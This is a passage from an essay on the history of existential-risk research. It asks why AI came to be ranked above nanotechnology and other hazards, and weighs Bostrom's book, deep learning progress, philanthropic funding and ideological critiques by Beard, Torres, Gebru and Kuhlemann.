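In 2018 Shahar Avin, Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues at the original centre instead proposed classifying global catastrophes without starting from a list of hazards. According to Beard and Torres, the six researchers asked which vital systems might fail, how the failure could spread around the world, and why people might not prevent it. An asteroid, a volcanic eruption and the smoke from a nuclear war can all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so better ways to produce food in the dark would help with all three. This approach makes it less useful to rank AI, or any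 other hazard, at the top.

### *Superintelligence*, deep learning and money

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and brought the argument to far more readers than any of the four publications had. In August Elon Musk, an entrepreneur with a huge audience, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a hedged comparison of the two hazards. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. Musk had already spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in June 2014, before the book appeared, so it may have strengthened his concern rather than created it.

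The book is also not a wholly separate cause. It grew out of a chapter on AI Bostrom had written for a broader work on existential risks, and it develops the same argument about intelligence and goals that Muehlhauser and Salamon had relied on.

Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, is a more likely cause of AI's rise. In autumn 2012, weeks before the Cambridge launch, Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Nanotechnology had no comparable success with self-copying machines. This difference in progress is the simplest explanation of why the two hazards tied in 2008 but AI ranked higher by 2020.

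There is also direct evidence that expectations about progress affect the ranking. Hadshar reports that when a follow-up question asked the tournament's participants to assume that machines able to replace human labour arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. In the 2026 survey, the assumption of rapid progress more than doubled AI's share of all catastrophic risk. These answers to hypothetical questions can't show what changed people's minds in the 2010s, but they do show that expecting AI to arrive sooner could lead someone to rank it higher, even if they had read no philosophy.

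Progress in AI alone would not have moved it to the top, because people also needed a reason to think capable machines would be dangerous. The Singularity Institute and Bostrom had given them one before the technology looked impressive.

Funding for work on AI risk followed the publications. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 had doubted that the Singularity Institute was worth funding, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Hardly anyone had worked on Friendly AI in 2012, but the new grants could allow people who worried about AI to make a career of it, and those who did later answered surveys as experts.

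### Where historians place the turn to AI

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves that followed a long prehistory of novelists and worried scientists. The first begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper, and they connect this wave with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The second grew out of effective altruism after 2009. Researchers in the more recent third wave are interested in whole systems and are less committed to any one theory of ethics. Beard and Torres stress that the waves overlap and many researchers have belonged to more than one.

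Beard and Torres place the decision to prioritise AI in the second wave. Effective altruists ask how important a problem is, how neglected it is and how much progress people could make on it. Beard and Torres say many of them chose AI because it was neglected and they thought they could make progress, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely catastrophe. This describes part of the movement well, but it leaves out Ord, who helped to start it and ranked AI first by probability. All four publications also appeared early in the second wave, so dividing the history this way doesn't separate their influence from the movement's.

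*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) starts much earlier and covers seventy-five years of attempts to prevent nuclear war, environmental breakdown and the misuse of new technology. For most of that time, people who worried about human survival worried mainly about nuclear weapons.

### Explanations by ideology and funding

Some critics think AI came first because of who ranked the risks. According to Beard and Torres, the first wave of researchers wanted a future of enhanced humans and superintelligent machines, and the technologies they hoped would create it might also destroy it. In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, drives the effort to build human-level AI.

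This helps explain why superintelligence was on Bostrom's list in 2002, when hardly anyone else took it seriously, but not why AI later came to rank above nanotechnology, which the same people had hoped for and feared just as much.

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, offers an explanation that depends less on transhumanism. She calls some risks "sexy" because they strike suddenly, fit neatly into a discipline, and flatter people's ideas about human ingenuity. Soil loss, freshwater shortages and overpopulation build up slowly and belong to no single field, so researchers neglect them. This plausibly explains why AI gets more attention than soil loss, but it cannot explain why AI ranks above engineered pandemics, which are just as sudden and as much a product of human ingenuity.

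Kuhlemann also objects to judging a catastrophe by the future people it would prevent from existing. She would count the harm to people alive at the time, so a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would matter a great deal even if everyone else recovered. By that measure, the superforecasters' 2022 answers would make nuclear weapons a much higher priority than their extinction figures do.

Beard and Torres worry that researchers may have withheld criticisms of effective altruism for fear of losing funding. If so, the published literature makes agreement look wider than it is. The tournament is a check on this, since one participant recalled that most of their teammates used anonymous usernames, and the superforecasters' careers did not depend on AI safety grants. The check is only partial because Open Philanthropy has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute.
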